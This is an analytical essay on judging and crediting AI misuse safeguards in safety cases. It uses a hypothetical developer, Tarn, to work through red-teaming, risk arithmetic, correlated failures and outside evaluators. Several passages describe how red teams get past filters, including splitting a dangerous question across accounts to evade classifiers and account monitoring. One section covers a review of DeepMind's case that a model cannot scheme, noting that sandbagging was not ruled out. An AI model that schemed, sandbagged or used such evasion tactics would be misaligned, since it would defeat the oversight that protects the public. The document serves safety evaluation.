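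Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Each red team member's results form a curve showing how the number of requests answered relates to the time spent getting past the safeguards.

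Testers who kept getting banned would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore tells testers when it would have banned them, lets them carry on and adds time to their score. A second red team finds out how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts adjust that figure for illegal methods that the testers cannot use. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the longest time anyone spent.

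The next step is to estimate how much these delays deter people, using what the paper calls an uplift model. For any version of the assistant, it calculates yearly risk as follows:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. The developer works out the risk with the safeguarded assistant available, then subtracts the risk with no assistant at all. The remainder is the risk that the assistant adds. (The published formula for the second quantity uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, apparently a misprint.)

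Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing people down. If u(t) is the chance of success with an unprotected assistant and s(t) is the chance with a protected one, then:

s(r/Q + E(r)) = u(r/Q)

A novice with an unprotected assistant makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same r requests take E(r) days longer and give the same chance of success. The figures below are invented for Tarn and simplify the paper's model, which treats E as uncertain.

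| Input | Where the developer gets it | Tarn's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year, a | Expert judgement | 10 |
| Damage per success, D | Expert judgement | 1,000 deaths |
| How long people keep trying, f(t) | Expert judgement | 90% stop after 45 days, 10% after 135 |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Expert judgement | 0.2% in 45 days, 2% in 135 |
| Chance with an unprotected assistant, u(t) | Expert judgement, using dangerous-capability evaluations | 0.5% in 15 days, 5% in 45, 20% in 135 |
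| Requests a day, Q | Expert judgement, using dangerous-capability evaluations | 10 |
| Time to get past the safeguards, E(r) | Red-teaming | 1 day for every 5 requests |

Ten requests would take a novice one day with the unprotected assistant. Tarn's filter adds two days, so the work takes three times as long. Someone who gives up after 45 days gets only as far as someone using the unprotected assistant would in 15, and their chance of success falls from 5% to 0.5%. For someone who persists for 135 days, it falls from 20% to 5%. Averaged over both groups, an attempt succeeds 6.5% of the time without the filter, 0.95% with it and 0.38% with no assistant. With ten attempts a year, the unprotected assistant would add 612 expected deaths a year and the protected one 57. If Tarn had set its threshold at 100 added deaths a year, it could release the protected assistant.

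Only the last row of the table comes from attacking the safeguards, and the verdict depends heavily on the other rows. If the experts had expected 20 attempts a year, the added risk would be 114 deaths and Tarn would have to hold the assistant back, even if the filter performed the same. The verdict also depends on the shape of the success curve. The filter makes attempts take three times as long but cuts the chance of success by about 85%, because in Tarn's figures the first few weeks of effort achieve very little. If the chance of success rose steadily with time, the same delay would cut it by only two-thirds.

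Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Their developer is hypothetical, so they measured nothing on a real system. They admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but think developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. For instance, the model assumes that attempts are independent of one another and spread evenly over the year.

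After release, the developer keeps testing. The red team searches the internet for new jailbreaks and has enough money to buy them on the dark web, as a novice might. Clymer and colleagues suggest drills before release so that the developer can meet the one-month limit for correcting a dangerous deployment. They prefer continuous testing to periodic testing because it is hard to project a safeguard's strength from one test to the next. A developer that tests periodically should make more cautious projections, in effect giving an ageing test less credit.

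The one-month limit looked safe when Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak, but they assumed that the jailbreak would not change how often people attempted misuse. Publicity could easily lead to more attempts, leaving the developer less time to respond. They also say the method is difficult to justify where a few answers could cause significant harm, and they leave dangers that develop within days as an open problem.

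Even this careful case relies partly on evidence other than tests. A promise supports the claim that the developer will fix problems within a month, and expert judgement supports the claim that the list of harmful requests is representative. A reviewer who accepted only test results would have to reject the whole case. The strict view works only if it is limited to deciding how much credit to give a safeguard and allows other kinds of evidence for the rest of the argument.

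### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover a system's whole life. They think AI safety cases could become "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already made. To prevent this, developers would identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable and change the design in response, for example by altering a model's training to limit what it can do with chemical, biological or nuclear material. By that standard, a filter added to a finished model is a late and fairly weak control, however well it performs under attack.

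They also find faults in how AI researchers write the arguments. In one published case about cyberattacks, evidence sits directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack, with no reasoning to connect them. Tarn would make the same mistake if it put a red-team score beneath the words "the assistant is safe". The score measures only how the filter performed against the red team at the time of the test, so Tarn needs a separate argument that the red team was at least as capable as real attackers.

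Feakins and colleagues also criticize safety cases that cover one stage of development at a time, such as a separate case for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. They think the stages affect one another too much for this to work. They also disagree that arguments about a company's training and safety culture are relevant only to weak models, because they think a company with a dangerous and poorly understood model needs a sound culture more.

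The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. Bowen and colleagues read British military standards as allowing testing to stop once a developer has confirmed one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues call this reading questionable because the armed forces keep re-evaluating equipment until they retire it.

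This critique supports the strict view's demand for evidence but counts against any simple version of it. Feakins and colleagues warn against turning safety arguments into the kind of fixed standards that safety cases were meant to replace. "No test, no credit" could easily become such a standard. Tarn could satisfy it with one brief red-teaming exercise, file the report and never look at it again. Someone has to judge whether the test was good enough, and it matters whether that person works for Tarn.

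### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published an unusually detailed examination of a safety case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026). They assessed Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind first claims that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

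Each reviewer worked about a day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people defending their own work. After reading the case separately, they mapped ways the model could cause harm, searched every step for defeaters (reasons to doubt it), weighed the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases" against the case's main supports. DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

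The reviewers found problems with DeepMind's safety case before they reached the tests. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or had written it only as research. The case did not define severe harm, so they supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths in a single incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it, particularly because its conclusion depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are actively trying to build.

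Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the stealth of top humans on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for DeepMind's inference that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test.

One of Barrett and colleagues' main findings about DeepMind's inability argument concerns the oversight it relied on. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal analysis for this claim, and no practical description of the oversight. They also doubted that oversight designed for people would work on software that acts faster and can produce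 more than humans can check. The oversight was an untested safeguard, so a strict reviewer would have given it no credit.

Barrett and colleagues argue that severe harm does not require great stealth, citing two accidents in which ordinary controls let through a faulty change. In 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike accident is enough to weaken DeepMind's premise. It does not show, however, that a model could cause such an accident on purpose and go unnoticed.

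In their review, Barrett and colleagues also say they think behavioural tests of a system whose workings nobody can inspect are not enough for a high-stakes decision. They want evidence about the developer's processes and organisation as well, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. A thoroughly tested filter would therefore meet only part of their standard. They acknowledge that they judged DeepMind's safety case by the standards of a deployment decision, which may not have been its purpose, and they praise DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. They attribute the argument's gaps to the state of the field.

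The review took about four months of one person's working time and completed only one round of comments. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks could not wait that long each time. Reviewers could work faster if they already knew the company's systems and did not have to reconstruct what the public document left out, which is one reason to place them inside the company.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

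In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, to narrow the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what outsiders know. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covered.

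According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic set four conditions for evaluators of the most advanced models: expertise, independence from the company, enough access to learn how the safeguards work, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. METR's arrangement nearly meets all four. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needs the company's approval to publish. Yet SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, where safeguards like Tarn's filter matter most. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

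Outside access has already revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August report, the company said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement was consistent with the estimate but sounded more certain. A similar gap in a report on safeguards could make a filter with mixed results look proven, and readers of the public version would have no way to tell.

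OpenAI announced its own programme, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November. It chose four organisations, whose assignments ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
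- Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training.

All four assignments concern the model's own behavior, and none covers the filters that stop customers from misusing a released model. The assignments are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. A single assignment cannot keep the evidence for a safeguard current if that evidence goes out of date when the model changes.

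Apollo's terms give OpenAI considerable control over the evidence. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* apply the same condition to redactions, which can cover the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

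Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's staff must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what a reviewer has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

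These terms resulted from hard bargaining. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Three days later, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over reports' full text. The companies still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose its examiner or negotiate the terms of publication.

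Under the strict view, an evaluator's right to report what it could not test may matter as much as its access. If Tarn's evaluator could write that it had tested the public chat page but had no access to the connection used by business customers, a reader would know to credit the filter only on the chat page. If the evaluator reported only that the filter passed, a reader might credit it in both places.

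### Does the rule ask for the impossible?

No test can prove that a safeguard is unbeatable, because a red team can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, and future attackers may know methods that the testers did not. If the strict rule requires proof that nobody can get past a safeguard, as a 2026 demand over Fable 5 did, it would block every model capable of serious harm. Developers and regulators would be unlikely to accept that for long. They would probably keep the strict wording and quietly accept a weaker test.

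Clymer and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that developers can deal with uncertainty by making cautious assumptions, but that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. After several false alarms, staff may stop taking the evaluations seriously.

Defenders of the rule reply that a developer needs to supply only a tested limit on the risk, which is much easier than supplying certainty. The example case allows for testers who succeed, and includes a measurement of how long they take. Tarn's red team spent one day getting past the filter for every five requests, and the team could have continued indefinitely. The filter still removed about nine-tenths of the added risk, because most novices would give up before getting past it. A developer can meet the rule with an imperfect safeguard, although how firm a limit a given number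 of trials can support is a statistical question.

This answers the objection that the rule blocks everything, but it is less successful against the objection that the standard will slip. Tarn chose its own threshold of 100 deaths, and its experts estimated the number of attempts. If the first calculation had come out at 114 deaths, they could have reconsidered their estimate of how many people would try, and nobody outside the company would have known. Fixing the threshold and the experts' estimates before the red team starts would make such changes visible, especially if an evaluator held a dated copy. The developer could still revise an estimate for a good reason, but it would have to explain the revision.

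A tested limit also doesn't help a developer that has had no time to run the test. The strict rule gives an assistant with a promising but untested filter the same score as one with no filter. Its defenders can reply that Tarn should install the filter anyway and not count it. Leaving it out of the score protects the public from overconfidence, but it gives Tarn's managers a poor estimate if they must choose between two untested filters, or decide how urgently to act when a tested filter fails and only an untested replacement is ready.

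## The case for giving partly tested safeguards partial credit

Giving an untested filter no credit means estimating the risk as if the filter always failed, and nobody has evidence for that figure either. On the view that credit should be partial, a safeguard should get more credit the more evidence there is that it works. Ignoring a partly tested safeguard would then misstate the risk, as would trusting it fully.

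Overestimating risk can lead to bad decisions. Suppose Tarn tested its filter well on last year's model, and can now afford either to retest it or to extend it to a business connection that has no filter. If the filter gets no credit until it is retested, extending it appears to achieve nothing, while retesting it appears to remove most of the risk. Tarn would then spend its money retesting a filter that probably still works and leave the business connection unfiltered.

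Some recent proposals allow for evidence that is incomplete or still improving. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends estimating the expected harm from a model's abilities and the conditions of its release, then updating the estimate as better data arrive. The EU Code requires a safety margin that allows for, among other things, doubts about how well safeguards work. Such a margin reduces the credit for a safeguard without cancelling it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies often leave the margin out, and lists as an unsolved problem how partial evidence of a model's robustness should affect the decision to accept a risk.

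### Grading confidence in an argument

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in an AI safety case using Assurance 2.0, the method that outside reviewers later applied to DeepMind's case. Their example is an argument that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks, so the argument does not depend on a filter. But one part of it does depend on a safeguard, which is the developer's promise to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

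That promise rests on three claims: that monitoring detects the attack within one day, that the developer revises its safety case within five more, and that staff shut the model down within another day. Each claim has two components, some evidence and an assumption that makes the evidence relevant (for example, that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency). The seventh component is the assumption that the three steps follow one another without delay.

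The authors gave each component an illustrative probability between 60% and 90% and combined the probabilities in two ways. Multiplying them, which assumes the components are independent, gave about 17% confidence in the seven-day promise. The other method adds up the doubts (a component at 90% has a doubt of 10%) and subtracts the total from 100% to get a lower limit on confidence. That limit fell below zero, so the authors treated it as zero.

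To be 95% confident in the promise, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A full safety case has many more components. A more thorough case also scores lower, since every claim the developer spells out adds some doubt. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, accept that the absolute figures mean little and recommend using them for comparisons.

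Comparing doubts can still help decide which to investigate first. In the example, one doubt is that new attacks may go unnoticed for weeks, and another is that managers under commercial pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure. Resolving the doubt about detection would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about managers would raise it only to 20%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues would start with detection, after also considering how likely each doubt is to be justified and how much work it would take to investigate.

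Assurance 2.0 also measures how much a piece of evidence changes someone's confidence. If Tarn's engineers were 90% sure of the filter before a test and 91% sure afterwards, the test added very little, even though their final confidence was high. A further test adds most when its result would be unlikely if the filter didn't work. Thirty more attacks by the same team using the same tricks would rarely produce such a result.

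### What a checklist of doubts does

Before doing this arithmetic, the developer has to look for defeaters. Some contradict a claim directly, as a published jailbreak would contradict the claim that Tarn's filter works. Others weaken the evidence, for example by showing that the red team had little skill. A third type shows that sound evidence doesn't support the claim, for example because it comes from last year's model.

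Barrett, Fox and colleagues provide a checklist to help with the search. It addresses faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, gaps in coverage and the biases of the people writing the case. Its questions include whether a key term keeps the same meaning throughout the argument and whether the writers looked for evidence against their own conclusion. The checklist makes people examine parts of the argument that they might prefer to skip, but it doesn't produce a score. The researchers want colleagues who did not write the case, and then outsiders, to repeat the search.

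The treatment of defeaters is closer to the strict view than the talk of probabilities suggests. If the developer can refute a defeater, the claim stands. If the defeater proves correct, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Until the defeater is resolved, the claim counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the conclusion that the system is safe. Only minor doubts may remain, and someone has to assess and accept their risk. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes the same all-or-nothing effect, in which a defeater of this kind either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged.

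Tarn can therefore make a weaker claim, such as "the filter fails against at most 10% of attacks", and defend that properly. It can't keep the claim "the filter works on this model" and lower its confidence to 70% to account for the test having used a different model. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend that anyone who wants to establish a probability state it in the claim and argue for it explicitly. Partial credit is easier to defend in this form, because a reviewer can ask what evidence supports the 10%.

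The developer also needs to record what it decided about each doubt, or defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and sets out 16 criteria for such a record. These cover who found the defeater, which version of the system it affects, how reliable the proposed fix is, what risk remains and what should prompt another review. Tarn's card might record that the filter was tested with last year's model, and that someone must reopen the question if the assistant starts giving longer answers. Gohar and colleagues warn that without such records, developers can game an audit and project false confidence. They tried the cards on two safety cases for physical systems controlled by software, not on an AI filter.

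### From test results to residual risk

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, reported in 2025 that some developers and outside researchers have begun using safeguard tests to estimate residual risk. Their inputs resemble those in the example by Clymer and colleagues: the risk without safeguards, test results and expert estimates about the attackers. The analysts vary each input to see which changes the estimate most.

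The Forum gives no formula. The simplest formula leaves out delay and multiplies the risk without safeguards by the share of attacks that get through. The figures that follow are invented.

Suppose experts expect 0.02 severe incidents a year, or one every 50 years, if Tarn releases its assistant without safeguards. A red team then makes 300 independent attacks on the filter, each representing everything that one attacker would try, and the filter stops them all. The filter could still fail sometimes, but Tarn can calculate the highest failure rate that would leave a reasonable chance of stopping all 300 attacks.

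A filter that let through 1% of attacks would have a 99% chance of stopping each one. Its chance of stopping 300 in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is about 5%. A worse filter would have an even smaller chance. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For any number of attacks n with no failures, the bound p satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

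The bound is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 attacks, the exact bound is 0.99%, and 3/n gives 1%.

| Evidence for the filter | Failure rate used | Severe incidents a year | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped all of 300 attacks | 3/300 = 1% | 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 | 5,000 years |
| Stopped all of 30 attacks | 3/30 = 10% | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 500 years |
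| Lapsed, so no credit | 100% | 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 | 50 years |

All three rows could describe the same filter, working equally well. The bound on the risk is ten times higher after 30 attacks than after 300 because Tarn knows less about the filter. Credit also falls gradually when a test goes slightly wrong. If one of the 300 attacks had succeeded, the bound would have risen to about 1.6% and the yearly rate to about 0.0003.

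The method comes from medicine, where researchers often have to interpret a small trial in which nobody was harmed. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the example of a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with an added protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the true rate is now below 31%. That is useful, but it doesn't come close to showing that the treatment is harmless. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use the 3/n rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, although the rule can make a rare side effect look more common than it is. Tarn's 30-attack figure could be too pessimistic for the same reason.

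A test on last year's model needs a further adjustment. Tarn could count each old attack as a fraction of a new one. If it chose one-tenth, 300 old attacks would count as 30, and the bound would rise from 1% to 10%. This would give the old test some credit, but Tarn would have to justify the fraction.

### Adding a second safeguard

Most developers use several safeguards, hoping that one will stop what another misses. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that combining alternative arguments can likewise increase confidence in a safety case, because the case then depends less on any one set of assumptions. Using several safeguards helps less if they tend to fail together.

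Suppose Tarn adds a monitoring system that looks for suspicious accounts and cuts them off before they get enough help to cause harm. Nobody has tested it, but the engineers assume that it misses 1% of attackers. If its failures have nothing to do with the filter's, an attack succeeds only when both happen to fail:

0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000002 severe incidents a year

That is one every 500,000 years. The engineers' guess lowered the estimate by a factor of 100, as much as the red team's 300 attacks did.

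Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats both. An attacker might split a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces and send them from several accounts, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as a way past some classifiers. The same trick could also hide the attacker from account monitoring. Each safeguard fails against 1% of attacks, so these shared causes defeat both in 0.1% of attacks. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each safeguard, coincide by chance in only 0.0081% of attacks, because 0.009 × 0.009 is 0.000081. The total is therefore:

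0.02 × (0.001 + 0.000081) ≈ 0.00002 severe incidents a year

The risk is about ten times higher than under full independence. Shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of it, because one rare event that disables both safeguards is more likely than two separate rare failures coinciding. Even if only 1% of failures had a shared cause, the risk would be double the independent figure. Improving the monitoring without reducing shared failures would hardly help, because the rate would still be 0.00002 even if Tarn eliminated every failure that the two safeguards don't share. If they shared every failure, the monitoring would add nothing and the rate would return to 0.0002.

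*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if their failures always coincided. The paper then compares seven techniques for making models behave well against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three inexpensive techniques, including training on human ratings, share almost all their weaknesses because they rely on the same basic training process. The analysis is theoretical and concerns a model's own behaviour, so it doesn't show how often a filter and a monitoring system fail together.

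Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons. With Tarn's figures, independent monitoring that missed 5% of attackers would bring the rate down to 0.00001. That is half the rate with monitoring that misses only 1% but shares a tenth of its failures with the filter.

Shared failures have nearly caused disaster outside AI. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes how a bomb with four safety mechanisms fell from an aircraft that was breaking up. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up made two others ineffective, which left one. Multiplying the failure rates of the four mechanisms would have understated the danger, because a single accident disabled three of them.

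AI safeguards may be especially prone to shared failures, since developers often build one model's safeguards from another model, or even from a copy of the same one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when similar AI models write, defend and test software, they can introduce, overlook and fail to test for the same flaw. It cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that is also true of filters, the assumption that they fail independently could be too generous for the next generation of models, even if it was reasonable for an older one.

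Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal how many failures they share. The Frontier Model Forum recommends also testing them together, because some weaknesses appear only then. But Tarn's red team would need to run about 3,000 attacks without a single success to show with 95% confidence that the filter and the monitoring fail together in less than 0.1% of attacks.

### Where the numbers can mislead

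The 3/n rule assumes that attacks are independent and that test attacks resemble future ones, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. But unlike patients in a drug trial, attackers search for whatever the safeguard handles worst, and once one finds it, others can copy it. In a public competition that Ziosi and colleagues cite, participants produced over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies.

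A large number of test attacks can also be misleading if the red team tried only a few methods. If the 300 attacks were variations on 30 methods, Tarn might have only about 30 independent results, and the bound would be about 10%. If they were all variations on one method, the exact formula would give a bound of 95%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about drug trials, where a report of no harmful effects means little until the reader knows how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

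Retries cause another problem. Tarn's calculation treats each test attack as one attacker's entire effort. If the red team had instead sent 300 single prompts, a 1% failure rate would mean much less protection, because an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Developers can reduce these problems by making the test harder than they expect real attacks to be. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many give their testers as much access as they expect real attackers to have, and sometimes more. Developers can also include the filter's eventual defeat in the estimate. Suppose Tarn expects one universal jailbreak a year and needs a month to fix it. The filter would then be useless for one month in twelve, and the yearly rate would be about 0.0019, more than nine times the 0.0002 in the table. Nearly all the risk would come from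 that month, so Tarn would reduce risk more by fixing jailbreaks faster than by running another 300 attacks.

Scores can also hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, as Ziosi and colleagues warn. The 95% in Tarn's calculation applies only to the filter's failure rate. The starting figure of 0.02 is an expert judgement. If the true value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.1, the rate with the well-tested filter could be anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.001.

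Safety engineers share this concern. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who found that supporters of numerical confidence methods usually illustrated the methods with examples instead of testing whether they worked. Some methods gave implausible results. In separate interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 viewed such methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

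Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to make expert judgement more reproducible by replacing the experts with 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, each assigned a role such as economist or policy analyst. The panel's estimate of the chance that developers had too little incentive to shut a system down was 67%, and repeated runs differed by only a few percentage points. The panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 general questions. But agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that their estimates about safeguards are correct, because all the copies may share the same error.

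Discounts also give a developer one more number to adjust until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose Tarn will release its assistant only if the rate is below 0.001 a year, and its only evidence is 300 attacks on last year's model. If each old attack counts as one-tenth of a new one, the rate is 0.002 and Tarn has to wait. If each counts as half, the old test is worth 150 attacks, the bound is 2% and the rate is 0.0004, so Tarn can release it. Both fractions sound reasonable, and the test results give no reason to prefer either. Assurance 2.0 allows similar adjustments, because analysts can apply a correction factor or override a calculated figure.

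### Making partial credit harder to abuse

Tarn could begin by reporting a range. For the old test, it might show 0.0004 and 0.002, along with the fractions that produced them. For the two safeguards together, it could show 0.000002 if their failures are independent and 0.0002 if they always coincide. Presenting a hundredfold gap to a board is uncomfortable, but the board would learn from it that nobody knows how the safeguards interact. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes a similarly modest claim for its model's figures, recommending them for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first.

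Tarn should also repeat the calculation with no credit for any safeguard whose evidence is in dispute. With the filter that stopped 300 attacks, the rate is 0.0002 even if the untested monitoring gets no credit. That is below Tarn's limit of 0.001, so the decision doesn't depend on the engineers' guess. If the filter had stopped only 30 attacks, the rate without the monitoring would be 0.002, and Tarn could release the assistant only by relying on the monitoring. Tarn would then need to test the monitoring before going further.

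Tarn can also fix its discounts before testing begins, along with its threshold and the experts' estimates. Its rules might be:

- An attack on the current model and filter counts in full for three months.
- An attack on the previous model counts as one-tenth, unless Tarn can show that the change doesn't matter to the filter.
- At least 10% of failures have a shared cause, unless tests of the safeguards together support a lower figure.
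- A safeguard that someone has defeated or switched off gets no credit until Tarn has fixed and retested it.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest constraints of this kind, or at least a written justification for each adjustment. Someone also has to be accountable for the result. Feakins and colleagues explain that in established industries, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. If that person approves a release based on a discounted test, the record should include the discount and the rate without it.

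Setting a discount in advance makes it harder to manipulate, but Tarn's one-tenth is still a guess. Tarn can check it each time it retests an old filter on a new model, by comparing the result with the failure rate it had assumed. If old tests repeatedly prove more reliable than the discount allows, Tarn has a reason to give the next one more credit. If a filter fails far more often than expected, Tarn has a reason to give old tests less credit or none.

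## The case for releasing a model on conditions

Tarn could restrict the release of its assistant instead of adjusting the figures in its safety case to discount an old test. It might offer the assistant only to 200 laboratories whose identity it has checked, limit how many questions each can ask in a day, and have staff read any conversation that looks suspicious. The arrangement would end after 60 days unless a red team had tested the filter by then. This is conditional approval, meaning permission to proceed that depends on stated limits, further evidence or a deadline. The limits and the staff reviews are compensating controls, or substitutes Tarn would rely on while the filter is unproven.

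People who favour this approach can agree with the strict view that an untested filter deserves no credit, but they disagree that Tarn must therefore hold the assistant back. The safety case then rests on the substitutes, so Tarn needs evidence that those work.

### Why release before the evidence is complete

A red team can measure how long it takes to get past a filter, but only real use shows how many honest customers the filter will block, how many banned users will return under new names, or what thousands of strangers will think of trying. OpenAI made this argument when it introduced its first Preparedness Framework, saying that it had to keep learning from real deployments if safety work was to keep up with the technology. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* quotes this passage and says the method has big advantages, but argues that it could fail in the most dangerous situations,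 when something changes suddenly and earlier experience is no guide.

Limiting access also limits what a developer can learn. Tarn's 200 laboratories have no reason to attack the filter, so 60 days without an incident would show whether it interferes with legitimate work, but would reveal almost nothing about whether it resists jailbreaks. Tarn would still have to pay a red team to attack the filter during those 60 days.

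Delaying a release also does harm, most visibly in cybersecurity, where the same ability serves attackers and defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the company's Astra model had reached its Critical cyber threshold, because it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. While defenders lack such a model, flaws that they could have repaired with it stay open.

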